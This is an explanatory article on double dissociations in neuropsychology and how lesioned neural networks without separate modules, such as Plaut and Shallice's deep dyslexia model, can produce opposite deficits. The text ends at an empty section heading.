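# Double dissociations from lesioned neural networks that have no separate modules

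## What a double dissociation is and how a network is lesioned

In neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, a double dissociation occurs when one patient fails at task A but can still do task B, and another patient shows the reverse. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. From the 1960s on, the pattern was used heavily by cognitive neuropsychologists, who study patients' deficits to work out how the healthy mind is organised. They usually took it to mean that the two tasks depend on separate components of the mind, often called modules, and that each patient had lost a different one.

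Artificial neural networks offered a way to check that inference. A researcher can train a network on two tasks, or on two kinds of item, then deliberately damage it and see what it can still do. The damage is called a lesion or, equivalently, an ablation. Apart from an early attempt in 1978, this work began in the late 1980s, and several groups reported opposite deficits after lesioning networks that had no part reserved for either task. If those results are sound, a double dissociation can occur without separate modules, and it is much less clear what researchers can infer from one about a brain. Researchers who delete parts of today's language models to find out what the parts do face the same problem.

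### Two patients who read differently

Reading aloud is a standard example. English has regular words such as *mint*, which are pronounced the way their spelling suggests, and irregular words such as *pint*, which would rhyme with *mint* if it were regular. People can also pronounce non-words such as *slint*. Someone who knew only the usual sounds of letters could pronounce *mint* and *slint* but would get *pint* wrong. Memorising whole words would be enough for *mint* and *pint* but would not obviously help with *slint*.

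Brain damage can impair one of these abilities and leave another largely intact. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two extreme cases. Patient KT, who had surface dyslexia, could read 100% of regular words and non-words but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB, who had phonological dyslexia, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest non-words. People with surface dyslexia tend to pronounce irregular words as their spelling suggests. Patterson and Behrmann (1997), in *Frequency and Consistency Effects in a Pure Surface Dyslexic Patient*, mention *pint* read to rhyme with *mint*, and *broad* read to rhyme with *road*. Patients may do fairly well on common irregular words such as *have* and *done*, but much worse on less common ones such as *soot* and *gauge*.

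KT alone shows a single dissociation, meaning that damage has left performance much worse on one task than on another. That is weak evidence for separate components, because one of the tasks may be harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) quotes the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Few people would conclude that the brain has separate reading systems for common and rare words. Rare words are harder for the same system to read, so the ability to read them is lost first when the system weakens.

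KT and WB together show a double dissociation, in which two damaged systems (here, two brains) have opposite single dissociations on the same two tasks. WB's case makes it much less plausible that KT failed on irregular words only because they are harder than non-words. If that were the reason, nobody should lose non-words first, but WB did.

Teuber's own definition also required that the two patients have lesions in different places. He wanted to find where in the brain a function such as telling shapes apart by sight was located. Davies explains that cognitive neuropsychologists dropped this condition because their claims are about components of the mind, wherever those are in the brain.

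They also had to decide how large a difference between two scores counts as a dissociation. Suppose a score counts as impaired when it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. A patient who scores just above that line on one task and just below it on the other would qualify, even though the two scores are nearly the same. John Crawford and colleagues therefore proposed that the two scores must also differ significantly from each other.

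### Opposite deficits from a single resource

Even two large and opposite differences can come from damage to one system. Suppose both tasks draw on a single resource, such as a pool of nerve cells, and damage shrinks the pool. Performance on task 1 stays high until about half the pool is gone, then drops sharply, while performance on task 2 declines steadily from the start. The figures below are invented.

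| Resource left | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 98% | 80% |
| 60% (patient A, mild damage) | 95% | 60% |
| 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 30% (patient B, severe damage) | 5% | 30% |

Patient A is much better at task 1 than at task 2, and patient B is much better at task 2 than at task 1. This is a double dissociation by the definition above, even though both patients have damage to the same single component. Neuropsychologists call such a result a resource artefact. The opposite deficits arise because the two tasks depend differently on how much of one shared resource is left.

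Shallice's remedy was to compare the two patients' scores on each task, as well as each patient's scores across tasks. In the table, A beats B on both tasks, whereas in a crossover double dissociation each patient beats the other on one task. A single resource cannot produce a crossover, assuming only that a score never goes up when the amount of resource left goes down. If A outscores B on task 1, A must have more of the resource left, but if B also outscores A on task 2, B must have more, which is a contradiction.

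KT and WB appear to pass this test. KT read all the non-words and WB almost none. KT scored 47% on irregular words, while WB scored 90% on real words in general. WB's score on irregular words alone may have been lower, but it would have had to be below 47% to eliminate the crossover.

Many definitions instead require that each patient score in the normal range on their better task. Davies points out that this cannot replace the crossover, because the two patients might still hardly differ on one of the tasks. The proof also assumes that the two patients' scores depended on the resource in the same way before they fell ill. This is part of a wider assumption in the field that all healthy people share one mental architecture.

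A crossover can't be explained by two levels of damage to a single resource. Whether it supports separate modules depends partly on what "module" means, and authors use the word in several senses. Bullinaria contrasts two definitions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's modules are innate, hard-wired and closed off from information elsewhere in the mind, while the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of those properties. Davies describes a looser, everyday sense, in which furniture or a stereo system is modular because each component makes a somewhat independent contribution to the whole. Some of the later disagreement about lesioned networks depends on which sense is used.

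### Units, weights and training

The networks in these studies consist of units, which are very simple processors, and connections between them. Each unit holds one number, its activation. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly the unit at one end pushes the unit at the other end up or down. A unit adds up everything that reaches it and passes the sum through a squashing function:

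aᵢ = sigmoid(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, aⱼ is the activation of a unit j that feeds into it, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to i. The bias bᵢ sets the unit's activation when it has no other input. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, 2.2 gives about 0.9, and −2.2 gives about 0.1. Bullinaria counts an output that should be 1 as correct if it is above 0.9, and an output that should be 0 as correct if it is below 0.1.

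The curve explains how the same damage can ruin one item and spare another. An output unit that should be on for two words might have a sum of 6 for the first word and 2.5 for the second. Both words pass, with outputs of 0.998 and 0.924. If a lesion cuts a connection that had been adding 1 to each sum, the outputs fall to 0.993 and 0.818, so the first word still passes but the second is now an error.

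In the simplest design, the units form layers. In a network for reading aloud, a pattern of activation over the input units represents a word's spelling, and a pattern over the output units represents its sound. The researcher assigns no meaning to the units in the hidden layer between them. One of Bullinaria's networks has 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so the network has 2,000 weights, plus a bias for each hidden and output unit.

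Nobody sets these numbers by hand. The researcher presents an input, compares the output with the target and computes an error, commonly half the sum of the squared differences over all output units and all training items:

E = ½ Σ (target − output)²

Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

The derivative ∂E/∂w measures how steeply the error rises as that weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Back-propagation is the usual way to calculate the derivatives, including those for weights before the hidden layer. The researcher repeats the steps until the network gets the training items right.

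Because all items share the same weights, training on one changes performance on others. Bullinaria took a partly trained reading network, trained it further on one word at a time, and recorded the error on *tint*. Training on *dint* reduced the error, because both words need the same changes for the ending *-int*. Training on *pint* increased it, because *pint* needs a long vowel there. Training on *comb* did very little, although the network's error on *comb* was as large as its error on *pint*. Training on the non-word *wint* had no effect, because the network already pronounced it almost perfectly and so its weights hardly changed. Training on *dint* helped *tint* more than training on *tint* itself did, because the error on *dint* was about eleven times as large and so produced larger weight changes.

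Over a whole training set, the changes that regular words require add up, while those that irregular words require partly cancel against the rest, so the network learns regular words sooner. An item is regular to the degree that it follows the same input-output pattern as the other training items.

With enough hidden units, training tends to produce a distributed network, in which many units and weights each contribute a little to every item. No single connection stores the pronunciation of *pint*, for example. Opposite deficits in such a network would be surprising because damage anywhere affects every item a little, so one would expect the weaker items to be impaired first wherever the damage is.

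In the networks described so far, activity passes through once, from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that run in loops, so its units influence one another over many steps. At each step the units recalculate their activations with a formula like the one above, until the overall pattern of activity stops changing. This stable pattern is called an attractor. Many starting patterns lead to the same attractor, and together they make up its basin.

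Attractors can correct a rough first answer. In some reading networks, one group of units represents the meaning of a word, and another group, the clean-up units, receives activity from the meaning units and feeds back to them. The spelling produces an approximate meaning, which this loop pulls towards the exact meaning of a known word. Damage can shift the approximate meaning into a neighbouring basin. The network then settles into a stable state that represents the wrong word, often one with a related meaning.

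### Five ways to damage a trained network

To imitate a double dissociation, a researcher trains one network and damages two copies of it in different ways or to different degrees. The copies stand in for the two patients. They are better evidence than patients in one respect, because they were identical before the damage, whereas researchers have to assume that the patients were similar.

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) surveys published models and distinguishes five common kinds of damage, each with its severity set by one number.

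| Kind of damage | What the researcher does | What sets the severity |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | Sets each weight to zero with probability q | q |
| Removing units | Selects each unit with probability q and sets all its outgoing weights to zero | q |
| Noise on weights | Adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve, to every weight | the variance of the noise |
| Noise on activations | Adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve, to the activations of units | the variance of the noise |
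| Scaling weights | Multiplies every weight by the same factor s, between 0 and 1 | s, where a smaller s is more severe |

Removing a unit is equivalent to cutting all its outgoing connections at once. For the same q, removing units and cutting connections therefore destroy about the same share of weights, but unit removal destroys them in groups. Noise on activations blurs a pattern, whereas removing units deletes parts of it. Scaling dampens the whole network evenly, and Guest and colleagues treat it as equivalent to making the sigmoid less steep. Researchers normally leave the biases unchanged because biases determine what the network does when it has no input. The choice among the five methods affects the resulting deficit in some models but not in others.

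The researcher also has to decide whether to damage the whole network or only one pathway, a set of connections between two groups of units. Small (1991), in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, argued that modellers had been careless about where they put the damage. Focal damage destroys a fairly well-defined region of the brain, and its most common cause is a stroke. Diffuse damage affects large numbers of separate nerve cells over a wide area, most commonly because of Alzheimer's disease. Yet one model simulated aphasia, a language disorder that typically follows a stroke, by adding noise to its connections, which is a diffuse method. On Small's account, removing hidden units is focal only if the units are next to each other.

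That last condition is awkward, since the units in most of these networks have no real position. Small lists several things that location could mean in a model, including the part a group of units plays in the cognitive task, its place in the computation (such as the input layer), or its literal position in a drawing of the network. Small thought the literal position might be the most faithful to brain injury, though it sounds the most arbitrary, because lesions follow the layout of blood vessels regardless of function. The comparison between network and brain is loose in any case, since weights correspond only roughly to the strengths of synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and one unit need not stand for one nerve cell.

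Patients often improve quickly after an injury, and damaged networks relearn quickly if training resumes. Bullinaria therefore advises modellers to check that the patient and the network are at the same stage of recovery.

Every kind of damage in the table except scaling involves chance. There are more than 17 trillion ways to remove 10 hidden units out of 100, and some will remove units that matter a lot for one kind of item. Guest and colleagues conclude that a researcher has to lesion the network many times at each level of severity and average the results.

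Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism can be the two tails of a bell curve of lesion effects. Somebody who makes a thousand random lesions and reports the two most lopsided results may well find a double dissociation, even if the average lesion harms both tasks equally. Neuropsychologists select in a similar way, though less deliberately. Bullinaria observes that the patients with the clearest dissociations are the ones who become well known.

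## The case for inferring separate components, and its logical limits

### How a second patient strengthens the argument

Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, harms the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber wanted to know whether these lobes have a specifically visual job. Showing that the same damage spares the ability to tell things apart by touch would not settle the question. Davies traces Teuber's caution to the psychologist Karl Lashley, who had removed parts of rats' brains. Damage to more than about 15% of the cortex, wherever it was, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but rats could still run a simpler maze with up to 50% destroyed. The complex maze just takes more cortex, so the result doesn't show that rats have a separate area for each kind of maze. Telling things apart by sight might likewise take more temporal lobe than doing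 it by touch.

That explanation becomes very hard to maintain if a second patient, with damage somewhere else, has lost touch but kept sight, just as WB's reading made it hard to blame KT's errors on difficulty alone. The second patient's intact sight also shows that the area needed for sight does not reach the second lesion, and the first patient's intact touch shows that the area needed for touch does not reach the first. Each ability therefore seems to depend on tissue that the other does not need.

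Teuber described this pattern as what was needed for "conclusive proof", but "conclusive" was too strong. The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the pattern does not logically imply separate components, and later called the reasoning "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

Cognitive neuropsychologists applied the same reasoning to components of the mind. Their best early example concerns memory. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Patient HM fitted this model. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards but could not retain new events, as though only the later stage had gone. The model could not easily explain patient KF, who after a severe head injury could recall only the first of two spoken digits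 but scored normally on a standard test of learning new pairs of items, as though only short-term memory was damaged. Shallice later recalled that when his colleague Elizabeth Warrington first suggested this interpretation, he told her it was theoretically impossible.

If long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needs and more, nobody could lose short-term memory and keep long-term memory. KF's case therefore counted heavily against the accepted model, and psychologists moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the short-term store for speech. Cases like this gave double dissociations their reputation, because the second patient had a deficit that the existing theory ruled out.

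Shallice carefully defended the method in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. In his summary of the book, *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991), he conceded that inferences from patients can go wrong because tasks may differ in the resources they need, people may have differed before they fell ill, and the brain may reorganise after an injury. He argued that these problems could not be critical, because in well-studied fields such as reading and short-term memory the conclusions from patients agreed with those from experiments on healthy people.

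### What the inference takes for granted

Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, list four background assumptions. The first is that the mind consists of components, in a fairly loose sense of "module". The second is that local brain damage can harm one component and leave others intact. The third is that all people have roughly the same arrangement of components. The fourth is that damage only takes things away, so a patient's mind is a normal one with some pieces missing or broken.

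The second assumption is about the brain, which a theory of the mind doesn't cover. Coltheart, who accepts all four assumptions, points out that two components could have quite different functions and still be thoroughly mixed in the brain tissue. Almost any injury would then harm both, and no patient would show a dissociation. So the absence of a double dissociation is weak evidence against separate components.

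The assumption of a common arrangement matters because the two halves of a double dissociation come from two different people. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, thought this assumption was probably false and used himself as an example. He was a native Russian speaker who moved to the United States as a young adult. When he was tired, he lost English words for household utensils but kept abstract English words. In Russian, the pattern was mostly reversed. He had never learned the names of many flowers and fishes in either language. A stroke that weakened everything evenly would wipe out a person's weaker knowledge and leave the stronger, and an examiner might mistake the result for a selective loss.

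Somebody whose strengths and weaknesses were the reverse of Goldberg's could then complete a double dissociation, even though neither stroke was selective. Goldberg also complained that very large dissociations are rare and may be statistical aberrations. He took the far more common small ones as a sign that function changes gradually across the cortex. His example is a fair warning about single cases, but it applies less to KF, since few healthy adults can recall only one digit out of two.

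Critics of the last assumption, that damage only subtracts, usually point out that the brain reorganises after injury. Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that this evidence concerns where activity occurs rather than what kind of processing is going on. For example, after damage to an area on the left side that is active in reading, patients often show more activity in the matching area on the right. The right side may have taken over the same job, or it may have supported a less efficient way of reading all along, which the patient now has to rely on. In either case, the patient is not reading by a process that healthy minds lack, so the reorganisation does not undermine inferences about the mind. It could still badly mislead someone trying to work out where in the brain reading happens.

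Researchers can ensure that two of these assumptions hold when they lesion neural networks. The damaged copies were identical before their connections were cut, and if nobody retrains them afterward, the damage only removes connections. If opposite deficits still appear in a network with no separate components, neither pre-existing differences between patients nor recovery can explain why the inference to separate components fails.

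### Shallice's exceptions, and a network that draws

Shallice himself complained that his colleagues had begun to treat inferring separate subsystems from dissociations almost as a logical deduction. He listed several kinds of system that could produce a double dissociation without being modular in the relevant sense.

One example is a topographic map, in which neighbouring cells deal with neighbouring positions. If one patient sees normally at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but is blind at 15 degrees, and another patient is the reverse, they show a perfect crossover double dissociation. Yet the cells at the two positions do the same job in one continuous sheet, and it would be odd to say they belong to different subsystems.

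His list also included overlapping regions, where two tasks share some of their machinery, and coupled systems, whose parts work together on both tasks. Davies describes a simple case in which both tasks use the same two components but depend on them to different degrees. As an invented example, suppose task 1 needs at least 80% of component M1's capacity and 30% of M2's, while task 2 needs at least 30% of M1's and 80% of M2's. Halving M1's capacity disrupts task 1 but leaves task 2 intact, and halving M2's does the opposite. This double dissociation reflects two real components, but neither is dedicated to either task.

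Shallice was much less willing to add distributed networks to the list. In 1978 Charles Wood had described a small network that learned two patterns differing at only two units. Removing one of these units harmed the memory of one pattern, and removing the other unit harmed the memory of the other pattern. Shallice objected that a brain has millions of neurons, no single one of which is likely to matter much. *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?* (Ganis and Chater, 1991) quotes his two conditions for a convincing demonstration. Each neuron should have only a small influence on the output before the lesion, and the researcher should not choose the neurons to remove by a complicated rule designed to produce the desired result. Shallice thought a double dissociation "most unlikely" under these conditions. He remarked in 1988 that there was as yet no suggestion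 that two lesions to a properly distributed network could produce a strong one, meaning one with very large differences between the two tasks.

Ganis and Chater built a network to meet his conditions. It produces a series of numbers, each calculated from the two before it:

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

Plotting each number against the previous one gives points that spiral in towards a centre if λ is below 2 and settle into a closed loop if λ is above 2. Near the centre, each step multiplies the distance from it by roughly √(λ − 1), which is less than 1 when λ is below 2. The network produces a spiral at λ = 1.95 and a loop at λ = 2.05.

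Ganis and Chater spread each quantity in this equation over a group of units, joined by many positive and negative connections, so that only the averages matter. A lesion weakens the network's feedback if it removes mostly positive connections and strengthens it if it removes mostly negative ones. Either lesion mainly multiplies λ by some factor.

| Effect of the lesion | λ on the spiral task | λ on the loop task | What the network can draw |
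|---|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 1.95 | 2.05 | Both figures |
| Feedback multiplied by 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.95 | Spirals only |
| Feedback multiplied by 1.05 | 2.05 | 2.15 | Loops only |

Each lesion abolishes one task and spares the other, though every unit contributes to both. This is consistent with the proof that a single resource cannot produce a crossover, because the proof assumes that reducing the resource never improves a score. Feedback does not meet that assumption, since loops need it high enough, spirals need it low enough, and damage can raise or lower it.

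The example is somewhat contrived. Ganis and Chater designed the network by hand, and the two tasks sit just either side of a threshold, so a 5% change is enough to make the network fail one of them. They acknowledge that one such system does not show that a large and biologically plausible class of networks would behave the same way. The example does show that Shallice's two conditions are not enough to rule out the effect.

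### Reversed association

The spiral network also helps to explain an objection that Dunn and Kirsner (1988) had already made on purely logical grounds in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*. They argued that one can always devise a single process that mimics a double dissociation. They also argued that researchers who interpret dissociations assume that a lesion, or any other variable, can affect one process without affecting the others, which hardly any psychologist believed by then.

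They proposed replacing the double dissociation with a stricter pattern, which they called a reversed association, in which scores on the two tasks move in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Three hypothetical patients are enough to illustrate it.

| Patient | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 |
| Q | 40 | 80 |
| R | 30 | 30 |

Suppose a single underlying process determined all these scores. If more of it helped both tasks, P and Q could not each beat the other on one task. If more of it helped one task and hurt the other, as feedback does for small changes in the spiral network, P's and Q's scores would be possible, but Q could not beat R on both tasks. So no single process can explain all three patients' scores, provided that more of it always moves a given task's score in the same direction.

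A neuropsychologist who finds a reversed association can therefore conclude, given that proviso, that more than one process is involved. *Beyond Existence*, by Kadlec and van Rooij, gives a counter-example to Dunn and Kirsner's further claim that the processes must be independent of each other. Suppose the score on task 1 is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and the second depends entirely on the first, with p₂ = −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises from 0.16 to 0.25 as p₁ goes from 0.2 to 0.5, and falls back to 0.16 when p₁ reaches 0.8. If the score on task 2 rises with p₁ throughout, the two scores first move in the same direction and then in opposite directions. This is a reversed association, even though p₁ determines both p₂ and the two scores.

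A reversed association also does not show that either process is dedicated to either task, since it can also arise when both tasks use both processes. The test helps researchers avoid inferring two processes when there is only one, but it does not establish whether the processes are modules in any of the usual senses. The crossover between P and Q is enough to rule out a shared resource that helps both tasks, even without this test.

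### When there are components, but not the ones inferred

Double dissociations can mislead an investigator even when a system has definite parts. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) introduced faults one at a time into a small electronic circuit, covering the main ways its wires and gates could fail. The circuit receives a stream of the letters *a* and *b* and performs one of two tasks, selected by a control signal. In repetition, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it holds on to one letter and ignores the ones that follow.

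Five of the faults abolished repetition alone, nine abolished rehearsal alone, and sixteen abolished both. A neuropsychologist with only these results might propose a repetition module, a rehearsal module, and a decision system that chooses between them. A failure of the decision system would explain the loss of both.

The circuit is a flip-flop, which stores a single bit in a computer's memory using seven logic gates. One half admits or blocks the input, and the other maintains the current output by feeding it back through a loop. Both tasks use both halves. An investigator who guessed this arrangement might well have rejected it, because they would expect damage to either half to impair both tasks.

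Different faults in the circuit cause the selective losses. If a wire in the loop breaks, repetition still works because each incoming letter sets the output directly. Rehearsal fails because the input is shut off and nothing holds the letter, so the output goes to a fixed value. Another fault disables the signal that returns the output to *a*. During repetition, the output then stays at *b* after the first *b* arrives, but the circuit can still hold a single letter if its output started at *a*.

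Chater and Ganis argue that the concept of resources does not apply even to something as simple as a gate with two inputs. The gate can fail in many ways, and two faults that leave the same proportion of its responses correct can have very different effects on the two tasks, so no single number can measure how much of the gate is left.

One could answer that the double dissociation correctly showed that, under the test conditions, some connections were needed for one task and not for the other. The error was to assume that these connections belonged to two large systems, each devoted to one task.

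In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater argues that two tasks might share all their machinery except for one tiny component each, and that damage to those components would produce a double dissociation as extreme as one likes. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. It would be wrong to infer separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts, although some small chemical step presumably differs.

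Another of Chater's examples involves no specialised component. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write properly. Someone who injures a leg can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The deficits are opposite because each injury leaves a workable back-up for only one of the tasks. Davies points out that workarounds like these do not by themselves conflict with the assumption that damage only subtracts, because they may just use intact components in a new way. But they mean that a patient whose performance on a task is normal may have lost a component that healthy people use for it.

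Chater concluded that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for discovering the structure of the mind. But even a single dissociation can be strong evidence against a whole class of theories if none of them can reproduce it. He mentioned phonological dyslexia, the disorder WB had, as a difficulty for some neural-network models of reading. Researchers have to judge case by case, alongside other evidence, whether a deficit supports a theory.

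### Evidence without proof

Chater's article was one of several in the journal *Cortex* that responded to Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* Another, by the psychologist Alan Baddeley, was titled *Double Dissociations: Not Magic, but Still Useful*. Coltheart and Davies (2003), in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, defended inferring separate components from double dissociations as inference to the best explanation, and Davies later developed this defence at length. In this kind of inference, a scientist compares the available explanations of some evidence and prefers the one that accounts for it best, though a better one may still turn up.

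Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not entail separate modules (in the loose sense), but he argues that hardly anyone had defended the rule that it does. No evidence in psychology entails an explanatory theory. Reaction times don't either, yet he observes that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much".

Davies does think that simulations such as David Plaut's, in which a network reads words through their meaning, gave researchers rival explanations of double dissociations to compare in detail. When theories of the mind were diagrams of boxes and arrows, there was only one serious candidate. A diagram with a separate box for each task offered at least the outline of an explanation, while a diagram in which both tasks used all the boxes offered none.

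This is a good answer to the charge of bad logic, but it makes the strength of the evidence depend on the competition. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows by how much. Let DD stand for the observation of a double dissociation, and compare the hypothesis that two tasks use separate components with the hypothesis that they share one network:

P(separate | DD) / P(shared | DD) = [P(DD | separate) / P(DD | shared)] × [P(separate) / P(shared)]

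The vertical bar means "given". The fraction on the left is the odds after the observation, and the last fraction is the odds before it. The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation favours separate components.

Suppose that separate components would produce a double dissociation in a given pair of patients 20% of the time, and that the only known way a shared network could produce one is a freak accident, which happens 0.2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.002 = 100, so someone who began with even odds should now be 99% confident in separate components.

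Suppose a simulation then shows a plausible way for a shared network to produce a double dissociation. If there is a 50% chance that a shared system would be of this kind, and this kind produces a double dissociation 8% of the time, the probability of the observation under the shared hypothesis becomes 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.041, and the likelihood ratio falls to 4.9.

| What researchers believe about shared networks | P(DD) if components are separate | P(DD) if the network is shared | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in separate components, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
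|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only freak accidents produce the pattern | 0.20 | 0.002 | 100 | 99% | 92% |
| Half of them are of a kind that produces it 8% of the time | 0.20 | 0.041 | 4.9 | 83% | 35% |
| They produce it as often as separate components do | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 50% | 10% |

These invented figures illustrate how far a simulation can weaken the argument. In the second row, the evidence is much weaker but still favours separate components. A double dissociation stops being evidence for either hypothesis only when both make it equally probable, as in the third row. The last column shows that evidence can favour a hypothesis without making it more likely than not. All this assumes that the pair of patients was not selected from many for being unusually lopsided, which would make the pattern easier to find under either hypothesis.

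Davies uses the same method, also with invented numbers, to argue that Teuber's abandoned condition about the location of the lesions was useful. He imagines a brain with only two locations. A shared system produces a double dissociation with probability 0.001. Separate components are equally likely to be spread throughout the brain or to occupy one location each. If they are spread out, the probability is again 0.001. If they occupy one location each, it is 0.1 when the two patients have lesions in different places and zero when the lesions are in the same place. If the lesion locations are unknown, and are equally likely to be the same or different, the average probability for separate components is 0.0255 and the likelihood ratio is 25.5. If a scan shows that the lesions are in different places, the average rises to 0.0505 and the ratio to 50.5.

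The gain depends on the components being in the same places in both patients. If they were as likely to have swapped places as not, the ratio would return to 25.5 and the scan would add nothing. Davies thinks it very plausible that they are usually in the same places.

The probability that a shared system would produce a double dissociation is the hardest quantity to estimate from patients, because nobody can be sure which patients have a shared system. Researchers can measure it in artificial networks by training a network on both tasks, damaging many copies of it and counting how often opposite deficits appear.

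## Opposite deficits in networks that read words through meaning

In 1988 Shallice knew of no strong double dissociation from a properly distributed network, but five years later he helped to produce a candidate. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe a network that reads words aloud by first working out what they mean. Damage to one set of its connections mainly impairs its reading of abstract words such as *role*, while severe damage to another set mainly impairs its reading of concrete words such as *rope*. The network uses both sets for every word. Plaut and Shallice's explanation requires only graded specialisation, in which a part of a network serves all items but matters more for some than for others.

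### Two patients who read through meaning

People with deep dyslexia make errors of meaning when they read single words aloud, such as reading *river* as "ocean". They also confuse words that look alike, such as *scandal* and *sandals*, and they can't pronounce non-words. The usual explanation is that they have lost the ability to turn letters directly into sounds, so they have to find a word's meaning first and then its sound.

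Almost all patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones, often by a wide margin. Patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. KF, who also had very poor short-term memory, read 73% and 14%.

In 1993 the one known exception was patient CAV, who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. CAV could read *applause*, *evidence* and *inferior* but not *milk* or *tree*. It is hard to see why merely weakening a reading system would make it lose *milk* before *inferior*.

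PW scored higher than CAV on concrete words but lower on abstract words. If the two patients' word lists were about equally hard, this is a crossover double dissociation. Warrington and Shallice had suggested that the brain stores the meanings of concrete and abstract words in separate places. Plaut and Shallice call that position "rather extreme" and offer the network as an alternative.

### Hinton and Shallice's network

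They started from a model that Shallice had built with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton and Shallice (1991) wanted to know why patients who confuse words with similar meanings nearly always confuse words with similar spellings too. They trained a network to turn the spellings of 40 short, concrete words into meanings. The words named indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects, with eight words in each category. A word's meaning was a pattern over 68 units, each of which stood for a feature such as *has-legs* or *for-breakfast*. About 15 units were on for a typical word.

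Two pathways shaped this pattern. A direct pathway ran from 28 letter units through 40 hidden units to the meaning units and produced an approximate meaning. A clean-up pathway ran from the meaning units to 60 clean-up units and back, and corrected the approximation. Hinton and Shallice included only a quarter of the possible connections between layers, which still left about 3,300.

They lesioned the trained network at many places and compared each output with the correct meanings of all 40 words, using the cosine of the angle between the two patterns. The cosine is 1 when the patterns match in everything but overall strength. The closest word counted as the network's response if its cosine was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than any other word's. Otherwise they recorded no response.

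With one minor exception, every type of lesion produced both errors of spelling, such as "cot" for *cat*, and errors of meaning, such as "dog" for *cat*, more often than random guessing would. Words with similar spellings start the meaning units off in similar patterns, and words with similar meanings have neighbouring attractors, so a lesion anywhere along the way can lead to either mistake. Neuropsychologists had tended to attribute the two kinds of error to separate impairments.

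After damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network read 75% of the food words correctly but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. Hinton and Shallice then trained a second copy from different random starting weights and gave it the same lesion, and it showed no advantage for foods. A neuropsychologist who saw the first network's pattern in a patient might well propose a food module.

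Plaut and Shallice later found equally strong effects in other versions of the network. After a lesion, one version read animal words more than 20 times as well as words for body parts. Another read animal words more than three times as well as words for outdoor objects. Small changes to the design affected which category was spared, and Plaut and Shallice concluded that these strong dissociations may reflect accidents in how a particular network learned. A large dissociation in one trained network is therefore weak evidence about networks of that kind. The evidence is stronger if there was a reason to expect the dissociation in advance and it recurs in a different network.

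### Adding abstract words

There was such a reason for concrete and abstract words. The psychologist Gregory Jones argued in 1985 that words differ in how easily people can make statements about them. For example, it is easier to think of things that are true of a rope than of a role. Jones's measure of this correlated at 0.88 with how easily people can picture what a word refers to. Plaut and Shallice represented the difference by giving concrete words more features.

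They chose 20 concrete and 20 abstract words in pairs that differ by one letter, such as *rope* and *role*, *tart* and *tact*, and *flea* and *plea*. This kept the two groups similar in spelling. They wrote a list of 98 features, including *found-woods* and *has-duration*, and decided by hand which ones applied to each word. The concrete words averaged 18.2 features and the abstract words 4.7.

The part of the network that finds meanings has 32 units for letters, 10 hidden units, 98 meaning units and 10 clean-up units. Five sets of connections join them:

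- letters to hidden units
- hidden units to meaning units
- meaning units back to hidden units
- meaning units to clean-up units
- clean-up units to meaning units

The first two sets form the direct pathway, and the last two form the clean-up pathway. Plaut and Shallice added a little random noise to the letters during training, so the network had to reach the same meaning from slightly different starting points. This encouraged it to form strong attractors. Training took 4,700 passes through the 40 words.

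Hinton and Shallice's scoring method, a fixed threshold on the cosine, might have favoured patterns with many features or those with few, even if the lesion had affected both kinds of word equally. Plaut and Shallice therefore trained a second network to turn meanings into sounds, joined it to the first, and counted a word as correct only if the whole system pronounced it correctly. The concrete words sounded about as similar to one another as the abstract words did, so there was no obvious reason to expect the second network to favour either group.

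### Two lesions with opposite effects

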